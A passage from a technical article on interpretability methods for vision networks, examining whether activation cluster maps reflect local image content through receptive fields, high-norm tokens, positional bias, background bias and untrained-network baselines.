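The recursion gives the same result. The field of one position in layer 3 spans 3 positions in layer 2, 7 in layer 1, and 2 × 7 + 5 = 19 pixels in the image. Neighbouring positions in layer 3 are only 4 pixels apart in the image, so their fields overlap by 15 pixels. Two neighbours can fall into different clusters even though they depend on mostly the same pixels.

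For ResNet-50's last grid, the table in *receptive field*, the software library that accompanies the article, gives a field 483 pixels wide, a spacing of 32 pixels and an effective padding of 239. The padding means that the first position's field starts 239 pixels outside the image. That field ends at pixel 243, beyond the far edge of an image 224 pixels wide. All 49 positions, including the corners, can therefore receive information from every pixel. The last grid thus lacks the guarantee that holds in layer 3 of the example, where the design prevents a vector from depending on anything more than a few pixels away.

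### The part of the field that matters

Pixels near the edge of a position's receptive field usually have much less influence on its output than those in the middle. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence by the derivative of the position's output with respect to each pixel. They call the area where the influence is more than negligible the effective receptive field.

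The simplest case has one channel, no nonlinear steps and filters whose weights all equal 1. The derivative is then the number of paths from the pixel to the position. With three layers of filters 3 positions wide, the field is 7 pixels wide, and along one dimension the pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers $n$ grows, the pattern approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of

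$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

For 12 layers of 3-wide filters, this is 2.8 pixels in a field 25 pixels wide. For 48 layers, it is 5.7 pixels in a field 97 pixels wide. The area that matters doubles in width while the theoretical field almost quadruples. When Luo and colleagues measured networks with random weights, the effective width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the power 0.5 that the formula predicts.

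The effective field of a trained network is harder to calculate. Luo and colleagues show that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, make the effective field smaller, while strides above 1 make it larger. They also found that it tends to grow during training. ResNet-50 has both skip connections and strides, so 483 pixels probably overstates its effective field by a lot, but the formula doesn't give the amount. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes measuring the effective field instead, by adding up the positive gradients over many images. This produces a bell-shaped pattern, whereas the theoretical field is a square.

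These measurements support the source claim for convolutional networks, at least roughly. But they average over images, and the derivative depends on the image, so a distant object may matter more in one photograph than the average suggests. The area "near the centre" can also include a lot of background if the object is small, such as a bird's head 20 pixels wide, which is smaller than the spacing of ResNet-50's last grid.

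### Precision that comes from enlargement

Most overlays hide this coarseness. NAVE, for example, interpolates vectors between the positions the network computed, and k-means then clusters the interpolated vectors as if the network had computed them.

Interpolation alone can then determine where the boundary between two clusters falls. Suppose a layer has one channel and the cluster centres are 0 and 10. If two neighbouring positions 32 pixels apart hold the values 0 and 8, linear interpolation puts the boundary 20 pixels from the first position, where the value reaches 5, halfway between the centres. If the second position held 10, the boundary would be at 16 pixels. The 4-pixel difference arises because 8 matches its cluster centre less well than 10 does, and the image need not contain an edge at either place. A smooth outline along a bird's neck may therefore look much more precise than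 the layer's values justify.

The overlay can also be in the wrong place. Araujo and colleagues give the centre of the field for position $u$ as

$$c = uS - P + \frac{r_0 - 1}{2},$$

where $S$ is the spacing and $P$ the effective padding. With the library's values for ResNet-50, the field of the first position is centred on pixel 2. Stretching the grid over the image puts that position over pixels 0 to 31, whose centre is 15.5. The whole map would then lie about 13 pixels too far to the right and too low, which is more than half the width of the small bird's head. Versions of the network with different padding have a different shift. A shift of this size could also lower the IoU of a cluster that responds to exactly the right pixels.

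### How attention mixes the tokens

A vision transformer's tokens start out much more local. Lee, Lee and Song (2021), in *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, compare the 483 pixels of ResNet-50's last field with the 16 pixels of a standard patch, which is all that a token contains before the first attention step. Attention then combines the tokens. If the rows of $x$ are the tokens and $E_q$, $E_k$ and $E_v$ are the learned matrices that produce their queries, keys and values, the result is

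$$\mathrm{SA}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xE_q\,(xE_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) xE_v ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each token's match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

For example, a token over the sky might have scores of 2 with itself, 1 with another patch of sky and 3 with a bird's head. The weights are then 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so two thirds of what the token receives comes from the head. No weight is exactly zero, so every token receives something from every other token in the first layer.

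Two features of the design help a token retain information about its own patch. The network adds the mixture to the token's existing vector instead of replacing that vector. Lee and colleagues also note that a token's query usually matches its own key better than other keys, because both come from the same vector. But they find that the attention weights tend to spread over many tokens, which has the opposite effect. How much a token retains about its own patch depends on training, so one has to measure it.

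### High-norm tokens and registers

The outlier tokens in DINOv2 are the best-known case in which a position in a hidden layer does not stand for the same position in the image. They correspond to plain background patches but hold information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models, once trained for long enough, reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store and process this information. In the 40-layer DINOv2 model, the outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15, and they appeared only after the first third of training. A cluster map from layer 5 would therefore avoid them, but one from the last layer would not.

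Darcet and colleagues gave the network another place to store this information by adding registers, which are extra tokens with learned starting values that belong to no patch. The network processes the registers along with the patch tokens and discards them at the end. The team retrained DINOv2 and two other transformers, DeiT-III (trained on labels) and OpenCLIP (trained on captions), with four registers each. The high norms disappeared from the patch tokens in all three.

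Cleaner tokens did not always give better maps. LOST, which finds objects from a network's features without labels, located 55.4 per cent of objects on VOC07 using DINOv2 with registers and 35.3 per cent without them. Adding registers raised its score from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III but lowered it slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

#### A reassessment in six networks

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on more architectures. In each network they counted the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. Like Darcet and colleagues, they trained linear layers to predict a token's position, the colour values of its patch and the class of the picture, here an ImageNet class. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary tokens, then for outliers.

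| Network | Position correct (%) | Reconstruction error | Class correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

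DINOv2-G, the model Darcet and colleagues studied most closely, shows the original pattern more strongly than before. DINOv2-S has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, so its "outliers" are the upper end of an ordinary range, and the class scores hardly differ. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, the outliers reconstruct their patches much less accurately than other tokens do and identify the class about ten percentage points more often. Both models are fairly small, so high-norm tokens aren't limited to large models.

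The position results are less consistent. Baxevanakis and colleagues say that the outliers did worse across tasks in these smaller models, but in DeiT3-M the difference is negligible, and in OpenCLIP-B the outliers gave the right position slightly more often. When they were wrong, however, their errors were larger. OpenCLIP-B's outliers were off by 6.4 positions on average, worse than the 5.35 from always guessing the middle of the image.

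The last two networks don't follow the pattern. Swin restricts attention to windows, and PVT shrinks its grid in stages. PVT's perfect score for position may be misleading, because its last grid has only 49 positions at the usual input size, so the top 2 per cent is about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same place, the linear layer can predict its position without any local information.

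The position test is a weak test of the source claim. Standard vision transformers add a position vector to every token before the first layer, so a token can keep its position while losing all information about its pixels. Reconstruction is a more relevant test, and the outliers did worse on it in five of the six networks. It makes sense to plot the norms of a transformer's tokens before clustering them. An attention map is not a reliable substitute, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright patches in DINOv2-L's map where the norms were ordinary.

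#### Do the artefacts stay in the background?

Boubekki and colleagues used NAVE to check where such artefacts appear. They divided images into five clusters using the small and base sizes of DINOv2, with and without registers. Some artefacts formed their own cluster and others joined a cluster that also covered an object, but most lay in the background. A few artefacts still appeared in the networks with registers.

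Boubekki and colleagues then repeated their object-location test. Registers raised the small network's score on VOC07 from 66.0 to 66.5 and the base network's from 63.8 to 65.7. Because these changes are small, they conclude that the artefacts mainly affect the background. The test can't firmly establish this, because it scores only the best of five segments and ignores the other four. The base network also gained 2.8 points on VOC12, which suggests that the artefacts have some effect on objects.

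These artefacts may also not come from high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in DINOv2's three largest sizes, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the small and base sizes. NAVE also divides every vector by its length, so high-norm tokens would form a separate cluster only if their vectors pointed in a different direction.

### Tokens that encode their own place

Positional bias may also cause strange clusters. A token may encode its position so strongly that k-means groups it with its neighbours whatever the image shows. The difference between queries and values in Stable Diffusion, described earlier, was one sign of this. In *What DINO Saw* (2026), Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues measured this bias in other networks.

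Ordinary photographs make the measurement difficult, because the sky is usually at the top and a token could reveal its height just by encoding "sky". Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. They trained a linear model on about 2.5 per cent of the patches to predict horizontal and vertical position from the network's output, and tested it on the remaining patches. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

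| Network | Training | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S+ | without labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2-S | without labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MAE | without labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | masks, starting from MAE | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The results for noise are striking because noise has no content for the tokens to encode. The values in some of DINOv2's channels rose steadily from one side of the image to the other, or outwards from the centre, regardless of the picture. Setting the four channels most strongly tied to position to zero lowered the score only from 0.86 to 0.84, so removing a few of these channels before clustering would not solve the problem.

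DINOv3's high score is surprising because the model doesn't add a position vector at the start. Instead, it rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so that attention reflects the distance and direction between tokens. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to turn a fixed random input into a grid of coordinates. The layer succeeded both with this rotation and with ordinary position vectors. It failed without position information and with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

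They therefore replaced DINOv2's position vectors with a two-dimensional form of ALiBi in which distances wrap around the edges of the image, so no token has a special place. They then trained the altered network to reproduce the original network's output, with the four most positional channels set to zero. The new network's $R^2$ on microscope images was −0.06, and it labelled objects in ordinary photographs about as well as DINOv2.

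In the examples, k-means on DINOv2's output divided a uniform alloy into rings or bands, while k-means on the ALiBi version's output separated the alloy's two materials. Pawlowsky and colleagues chose these examples to show the problem. The two networks gave similar cluster maps for ordinary photographs, so NAVE's maps of birds may be largely free of it. The problem would be a more serious concern for X-rays, satellite images and other pictures unlike the ones in training.

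The ALiBi network has drawbacks. It uses about three times as much memory as the original network on an image 1,500 pixels wide (765 megabytes against 240). When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog, the ALiBi network's tokens also followed local colour and texture more than the original network's did, and the dog's head no longer appeared as a single region. Some of the position information in DINOv2 may help it represent large objects.

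### Changing pixels inside and outside the region

The most direct test of the source claim is to change the pixels of the region, then the pixels around it, and compare how far the cluster's vectors move. Let $C$ be the cluster's positions in the original image $x$, and let $a(p; x)$ be the vector at position $p$. For a changed image $x'$, the average movement is

$$M(x') = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{p \in C} \frac{\lVert a(p; x') - a(p; x) \rVert}{\lVert a(p; x) \rVert} .$$

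Dividing by the original length stops a few high-norm tokens from dominating the average. If cluster 8 depends on birds' heads, $M$ should be large when the head changes and small when the background changes. If $M is larger when the background changes, the cluster's vectors resemble DINOv2's outliers. If the vectors hardly change even when both the head and the background do, they probably encode position.

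Pixels from many other photographs are a better replacement than grey fill, which leaves an outline that the network may respond to. Layer masking would keep the outside pixels out altogether, but it would also change every vector that normally uses context. If a head fills 5 per cent of the image, replacing the other 95 per cent could move the vectors further than replacing the head, simply because more of the image has changed. Replacing patches the same size as the head, at several distances from it, makes the comparison fairer.

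The size of $M$ also has to be judged against the spacing of the clusters. A movement of 0.2 means little if the nearest other cluster centre is five times as far away, but a lot if it takes most of the vectors into another cluster. All these measurements are made at the hidden layer, so they don't show whether the network's answer changes as well.

#### Random backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) changed only the image background. They studied concept embeddings, which are linear classifiers that decide from the activation vector at each position whether a concept is present there. Unlike unsupervised clusters, these classifiers are trained on masks supplied by people, but both use the same activation vectors.

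Schwalbe and colleagues studied 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from a labelled part of ImageNet in seven networks, some convolutional and some transformers. They cut out each object with its mask and pasted it onto photographs of places, mosaics of eight irregular pieces of such photographs, and scenes from an image generator. They excluded backgrounds for which an ImageNet classifier ranked the concept among its top five predictions, to avoid backgrounds that already contained the object.

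They first trained the classifiers on the original photographs and tested them on pasted ones. The table gives the percentage change in IoU on each kind of background, relative to a mixture of all kinds. These results are for late layers, averaged over the seven networks, and use a version that trains one classifier per image and averages the classifiers' weights.

| Concept | Machinery | Indoors | Road | Field | Gardens |
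|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −31.9 | −14.9 | −1.7 | +12.1 | +2.9 |
| Train | −30.8 | −16.9 | −4.4 | +10.0 | +2.7 |
| Horse | −17.4 | −10.1 | +1.9 | +7.0 | +2.0 |
| Red fox | −15.8 | −12.7 | −2.4 | +4.8 | +3.9 |
| Cat | −0.5 | +6.9 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| Potted plant | −3.9 | +7.1 | +7.2 | −1.6 | −20.9 |

The background clearly matters. Cats did better indoors, and most other objects did much worse in front of machinery, which Schwalbe and colleagues suggest may be because of its rich texture. They are most concerned about roads, because a driving system might miss an animal there, but in their figures the effect of roads on animals looks modest, with a fall of 2.4 per cent for foxes and a slight rise for horses.

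IoU can fall even when the object's own vectors haven't changed, because the classifier may mark parts of the new background. Potted plants did worst in front of gardens, most likely because gardens are full of plants and the classifier marked some of them.

Schwalbe and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the pasted images, and the resulting weights differed considerably from the original ones. The new classifiers did better on random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs, even when trained with only one pasted version of each photograph. Some of the background bias therefore came from the photographs used to train the original classifiers, and this part can be fixed without changing the network. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that any bias left after retraining may lie in the network's own representation.

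The same pasted images could test an unsupervised cluster. One would keep the cluster centres from the original photographs, assign the vectors of the pasted images to them, and count how many positions on the bird's head are still in cluster 8. A separate count of the background positions that have newly joined cluster 8 would show how often the new scenery produces similar vectors. IoU alone cannot separate these two counts.

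## Does the map come from training, or from the image and the segmentation model?

An untrained convolutional network would pass some of the tests in the last section. Its filters have the same widths and strides as a trained network's, so its activation vectors also depend mainly on the pixels beneath them. Even in a network that has learned nothing, a cluster could therefore lie over the birds' heads and change when the heads change. If the outlines come from a segmentation model, they will be equally neat for every network. Showing that training produced the map requires a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gets without the training.

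### Boundaries that survive random weights

Suppose a picture has two areas, each a single colour: a sky with colour values (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) and a bird with (0.4, 0.3, 0.2). An untrained layer multiplies each pixel's colour by the same matrix of random weights, so all sky pixels get one vector and all bird pixels get another. Running k-means on these vectors with two clusters therefore reproduces the bird's outline exactly.

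Real photographs have no perfectly flat areas, but random weights also keep similar colours close together. If the weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1/c$, the squared distance between two colours $a$ and $b$ stays the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(a-b) \rVert^2 = \lVert a-b \rVert^2 .$$

The squared distance typically differs from this average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/c}$ of the average. For the sky and the bird, the squared distance is 0.66, and a random layer with 64 channels typically changes it by about 18 per cent. Wider filters also roughly preserve the distances between small windows of pixels, so differences in texture remain too. Later layers distort the distances more, but two positions with identical windows still get identical vectors.

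Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured how well untrained networks locate objects. They added up the channels at each position of the last feature map, marked the positions above the average, and compared the resulting box with the true one. They counted an IoU of at least 0.5 as a success. A box around the whole image also succeeds fairly often, because many photographs show one large object. The last column gives the untrained network's gain over the whole-image box as a share of the trained network's gain.

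| Photographs | Network | Whole-image box | Untrained | Trained on ImageNet | Share of gain without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 38.8 | 48.2 | 51.9 | 72% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | 38.8 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 14% |
| CUB | ResNet-50 | 19.1 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 88% |
| CUB | ViT-Base | 19.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 43% |

ResNet-50 has most of this ability before training, while the vision transformer gains much more from training. The result also depends on how the activations are read. Class activation mapping weights the channels by the classifier's final layer. With random weights in that layer, the untrained ResNet-50 scored only 33.8 on ImageNet, worse than a box covering the whole image.

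Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU sets more of their values to zero. In support of this, replacing ReLU with a sigmoid, which levels off for large inputs, lowered the untrained ResNet-50's score on CUB from 41.8 to 22.6. But softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero, raised the score to 51.6, so exact zeros can't be the whole explanation. Both ReLU and softplus suppress negative values and let positive ones grow without limit, which makes strong responses to texture stand out. NAVE divides every vector by its length, which removes much of this difference in total strength, so these figures do not carry over to NAVE directly.

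### Null baselines

An untrained network is only one of several useful baselines. Each keeps some of the ingredients of the map and replaces the rest.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score for the studied network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same network with random weights | Image, architecture, clustering | The architecture alone produces the match |
| K-means on raw pixel colours | Image, clustering | Differences in colour are enough |
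| Superpixels from SLIC | Image, with colour and nearness | Compact areas of similar colour already match the objects |
| Another network's activations in the same masks | Image, masks, clustering | Any trained network would group the segments equally well |
| Random masks of equal area | Image, network, clustering | Segments of this size would do as well anywhere in the picture |

A tie between ResNet-50 and another network, such as CLIP, shows only that the grouping isn't specific to ResNet-50. If both put wheels in one group, both may well have learned to represent wheels. An untrained network is a stricter comparison for methods such as HU-MCD. Random filters might group SAM's wheel segments just because wheels are round and dark.

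Comparing against random masks is important when the regions come from outside the studied network. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates which parts of an image affect each step of a vision-language model's written reasoning. It uses DINOv3's features to divide the image into regions, typically between 16 and 128. For comparison, it also uses single tokens, random rectangles and the cells of a regular grid. If object-shaped regions did no better than random rectangles, their neat outlines would make the overlay easier to read but no more accurate.

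The fine detail in such an overlay can also come from outside the studied model. Kang and colleagues estimate a score for each region, then divide it among the region's patches in proportion to DINOv3's attention. If a region has a score of 1 and two patches with attention 0.3 and 0.1, the patches get 0.75 and 0.25. The studied model affects the region's total score, but DINOv3 determines the region's outline and which patch inside it looks brightest.

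### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the comparison with random weights as a formal test of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back to the image, gave similar maps even when the upper layers were random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, from which the networks could not learn the real classes.

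To apply the weight test to NAVE, one randomises the network's weights, runs the same photographs through it and clusters the new activations from scratch. The old cluster centres can't be reused, because the random network's channels don't correspond to the trained network's. The new cluster numbers are arbitrary, so one has to compare the regions themselves or score both maps against the same labelled masks.

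The order of randomisation also has to change. A saliency map depends on every layer between the image and the class score, but a cluster map from block 3 doesn't use block 4 or the classifier. Randomising those leaves the map unchanged, however much the network learned, so the test has to randomise the layers that produce the map. With HU-MCD or ACE, the outlines still won't change, because they come from SAM or SLIC, so the test can only check how the segments are grouped.

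One objection to the test is that randomising layers from the output down leaves the early activations intact, so an accurate saliency map should still partly resemble the original. Randomising all the layers avoids this problem. Another objection is that a map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, would change completely and pass. The test can therefore rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is accurate. The same is true of the label tests that it inspired Oikarinen and colleagues to devise.

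A deeper objection, raised by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is that a random network may preserve or amplify structure in its input, and an explanation method might describe this correctly. If a random network separates birds from sky, a map that shows the separation is accurate. This is a good defence of the method, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the separation. To show that, we need a score on which the trained network does better than the random one.

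### Trained and untrained encoders in NAVE

Boubekki and colleagues made this comparison with their object-location test, in which a photograph counts as a success if the best of five segments matches a labelled box. All the encoders in the table are small vision transformers.

| Training | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 42.8 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
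| STL-10, with labels | 44.2 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 68.7 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| DINO, without labels | 62.7 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, without labels | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

Training on ImageNet's labels added 23.5 points on VOC07 and 16.1 on COCO20k. The gain on VOC07 was nearly as large with enclosing boxes as with the cautious ones, at 74.9 for the trained encoder and 52.9 for the untrained one. Self-supervised training came close to training with labels, and DINOv2 did slightly better on COCO20k. DINOv2 had a much larger training set than DINO, so we can't attribute its lead over DINO to the training method alone.

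Training on chest X-rays or STL-10 gave no improvement on either edition of PASCAL VOC. This casts some doubt on the bird-head cluster, which came from a network trained on STL-10. The result doesn't refute the cluster, because that network was a ResNet-18 and the photographs were STL-10's own, but the cluster needs to be compared with the output of an untrained ResNet-18. Boubekki and colleagues ran an untrained ResNet-18 on one STL-10 picture, of a person in front of a car. They made 20 maps with each network, coloured every segment with its average colour, and averaged the maps. The person's silhouette didn't appear with the untrained network. It appeared with the STL-10 network only when they used ten clusters, and with the ImageNet network when they used five or ten.

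They attribute this to ImageNet having a "person" class, which STL-10 lacks. However, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include only a few kinds of people, such as scuba divers, and its size and variety could explain the difference equally well. They also suggest that the STL-10 network's map with ten clusters separated the person by colour. A baseline of raw pixels would test this.

The choice of baseline affects how large the benefit of training looks. SLIC and the untrained encoder scored about the same on the two editions of PASCAL VOC, and Boubekki and colleagues treat these two methods as equivalent. But on COCO20k the untrained encoder scored 9.5 points higher than SLIC. The ImageNet encoder scored 25.6 points higher than SLIC there, so over a third of that lead required no training.

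With three clusters instead of five, the gap between the ImageNet and untrained encoders shrinks to 9.4 points on VOC07 (62.0 against 52.6) and 4.2 on COCO20k (53.6 against 49.4). Dividing an image into a few large areas can produce matches for many boxes without learned features. With seven clusters, the gap is 24.3 points on VOC07, because the untrained encoder's score falls further.

These baselines apply only to the small transformer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 52.1 on VOC07, but the object-location test didn't include an untrained ResNet-50. Untrained ResNet-50s did so well in Cao and Wu's test that the untrained transformer's 45.2 may be too low a baseline for the trained one. The larger transformer trained on ImageNet scored below the small untrained one, although this may only be because it divided objects too finely to match the boxes. Scoring above the right baseline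 is evidence of learning, but failing to do so doesn't rule it out.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomised networks

Recent work has applied similar controls to sparse autoencoders, mostly in language models, where a token is a word or part of a word. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each pattern based on examples of text that activated it. The same language model then judged whether the tokens highlighted in new examples fit the description.

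In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. On several measures, weights redrawn with the trained weights' mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. A test that uses only the starting weights may therefore find a difference that comes partly from the size of the weights.

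The descriptions were probably accurate in both cases, but for different kinds of pattern. For each pattern, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the pattern's activation that falls on token $v$. A pattern that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of $\log 8$. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models it stayed lower, so most patterns were probably tied to one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'bird'" is easy to write and scores well, but it needs no learned computation.

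The visual counterpart would be a pattern for "blue patches" or "vertical stripes". One could sort patches by colour and texture and compute the same entropy over these groups. A cluster that covers birds' heads of many colours and textures would be better evidence of learning than one that covers only dark spots on a pale background.

Scores that use labels distinguish trained from random networks more clearly. On most supervised measures in *SAEBench* (2025), including how well a few patterns predict a labelled concept, autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B did much better than those trained on its random version. Their automatic description scores were only slightly higher. The random network's autoencoders scored higher on one supervised measure, but the classifiers that measure relies on start from much lower accuracy in the random network, so the two scores are hard to compare.

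*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the network trained but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for predicting labelled concepts, against 0.90 and 0.72 for a fully trained autoencoder. In the mildest version, each pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That left up to 36 per cent of the pattern's squared length free to learn ($1 - 0.8^2$), which is a lot of freedom in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. Versions with fully frozen parts stayed competitive too, so high scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The results don't show that the network's training was irrelevant, because even a random direction in a trained network's activation space picks up learned information.

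For vision, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used shuffled captions as a different control in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cut each image into 16 squares and had one model caption them. A language model then described each pattern from the captions and predicted its strength on other images. For an autoencoder trained on DINOv2's output for bird photographs, the average correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.35. It fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the captions, so the description depends on what is in each square, and the language model isn't merely guessing. But an untrained network with a pattern for blue squares could also pass this control, so it doesn't replace a test with random weights.

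### Errors in the segmentation model's outlines

When the masks come from SAM, the trained and untrained networks receive the same ones, so a comparison between them can't reveal a bad mask. Masks of the wrong size are one likely problem. Suppose SAM outlines a whole bird, and the head fills a fifth of the area. Averaging the activations inside the mask then gives roughly

$$\bar{a} = 0.2\, a_{\text{head}} + 0.8\, a_{\text{body}} .$$

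Two birds with identical heads and different bodies will have quite different averages, so no head cluster would appear even if the network represented heads distinctly. If SAM instead cuts a patterned wing into six pieces, the wing produces six vectors and gets more weight in k-means than a plain wing that stays whole.

With HU-MCD, a texture that crosses from a door onto a wall may get no mask at all. Clustering the same network's activations without masks, as NAVE does, helps check for this. If a NAVE cluster regularly crosses the edges of SAM's masks, the masks are probably hiding a distinction the network makes.

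### Accurate masks for the wrong word

Models that take a phrase, such as SAM 3, supply a name as well as an outline. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested whether the name fits. Their benchmark, CAFE, has 2,146 edited photographs, each with a mask, a correct phrase and a misleading one. Some edits change an object's surface, such as a suitcase painted with a giraffe's pattern. Others change the surroundings, such as a teddy bear placed in snow, where the misleading phrase is "polar bear". The third kind keeps the object's shape but changes its material, such as an aeroplane turned into a cloud, where the correct phrase is "cloud" and the misleading one is "real airplane".

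The table gives the percentage of misleading phrases for which each system returned a mask with enough confidence to count as a match.

| System | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
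| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

Most of the masks that SAM 3 wrongly returned for misleading phrases overlapped the edited object. It returned a mask with an IoU of at least 0.3 with that object for 20.5 per cent of all misleading phrases. A mask that closely fits the teddy bear is therefore no evidence that "polar bear" is the right name. Grounded SAM 2, which is similar to the system ConEx uses to find its concepts, accepted nearly every misleading phrase. When the phrase was correct, it located objects about equally well in all three groups. Adding a language model to check SAM 3's masks helped most with materials but made the results for surroundings slightly worse.

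These error rates come from deceptive scenes that Liang and colleagues made with an image generator, not from ordinary photographs. People removed poor edits and kept only 4.4 per cent of the 48,423 results. The high rate for materials also partly reflects how people use words. Many people would call a crystal sculpture of a dove a dove, and a model that ignores "living" in "living dove" would fail the test without confusing one object with another. The rates for surface and surroundings are easier to interpret. SAM 3 did fairly well on both, so most of its masks for "polar bear" in an ordinary collection probably cover polar bears.

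Even a correct label is weak evidence of what the studied network's vectors encode, because it describes only the object in the region. SAM 3 would label a polar bear the same way whether the network encoded the animal, white fur or snow. Wrong labels can make the problem worse if both models rely on the same cue. Suppose the studied network identifies polar bears mainly by snow. Its vectors for a teddy bear in snow could then join the polar bear cluster. If SAM 3 also labels the toy "polar bear", the mask and the cluster will agree, which raises the IoU even though both are wrong.

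Running CAFE's pictures through the studied network could help to separate these possibilities. One would keep the cluster centres from ordinary photographs and see which cluster the edited object joins. If the giraffe-patterned suitcase joins the "giraffe" cluster, the cluster probably encodes the coat's pattern more than the animal. One should also run the test on an untrained copy of the network, with its own clusters, because random filters would also give similar activations to two areas with the same pattern.

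## Would another run, layer or number of clusters give the same map?

A map that outperforms every null baseline may still depend heavily on the investigator's settings. K-means starts from random centres, and the investigator chooses the number of clusters, the layer, the photographs and the measure of distance. Methods that begin with segments also require a choice of segment size, which matters because a vector for a whole bird and a vector for its head can fall into different clusters. If a small change to one of these settings breaks up cluster 8, the "bird-head cluster" is as much a result of the settings as of the network.

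### Scoring the agreement between two maps

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 8 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. The adjusted Rand index gets around this by comparing pairs of positions. Let $P$ be the number of all possible pairs, $P_1$ the pairs that share a cluster in the first map, $P_2$ those that share one in the second, and $P_{12}$ those that share one in both. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{P_{12} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_1 P_2}{P},$$

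where $E$ is the number of shared pairs to expect if the clusters kept their sizes but their members were random. Identical maps score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

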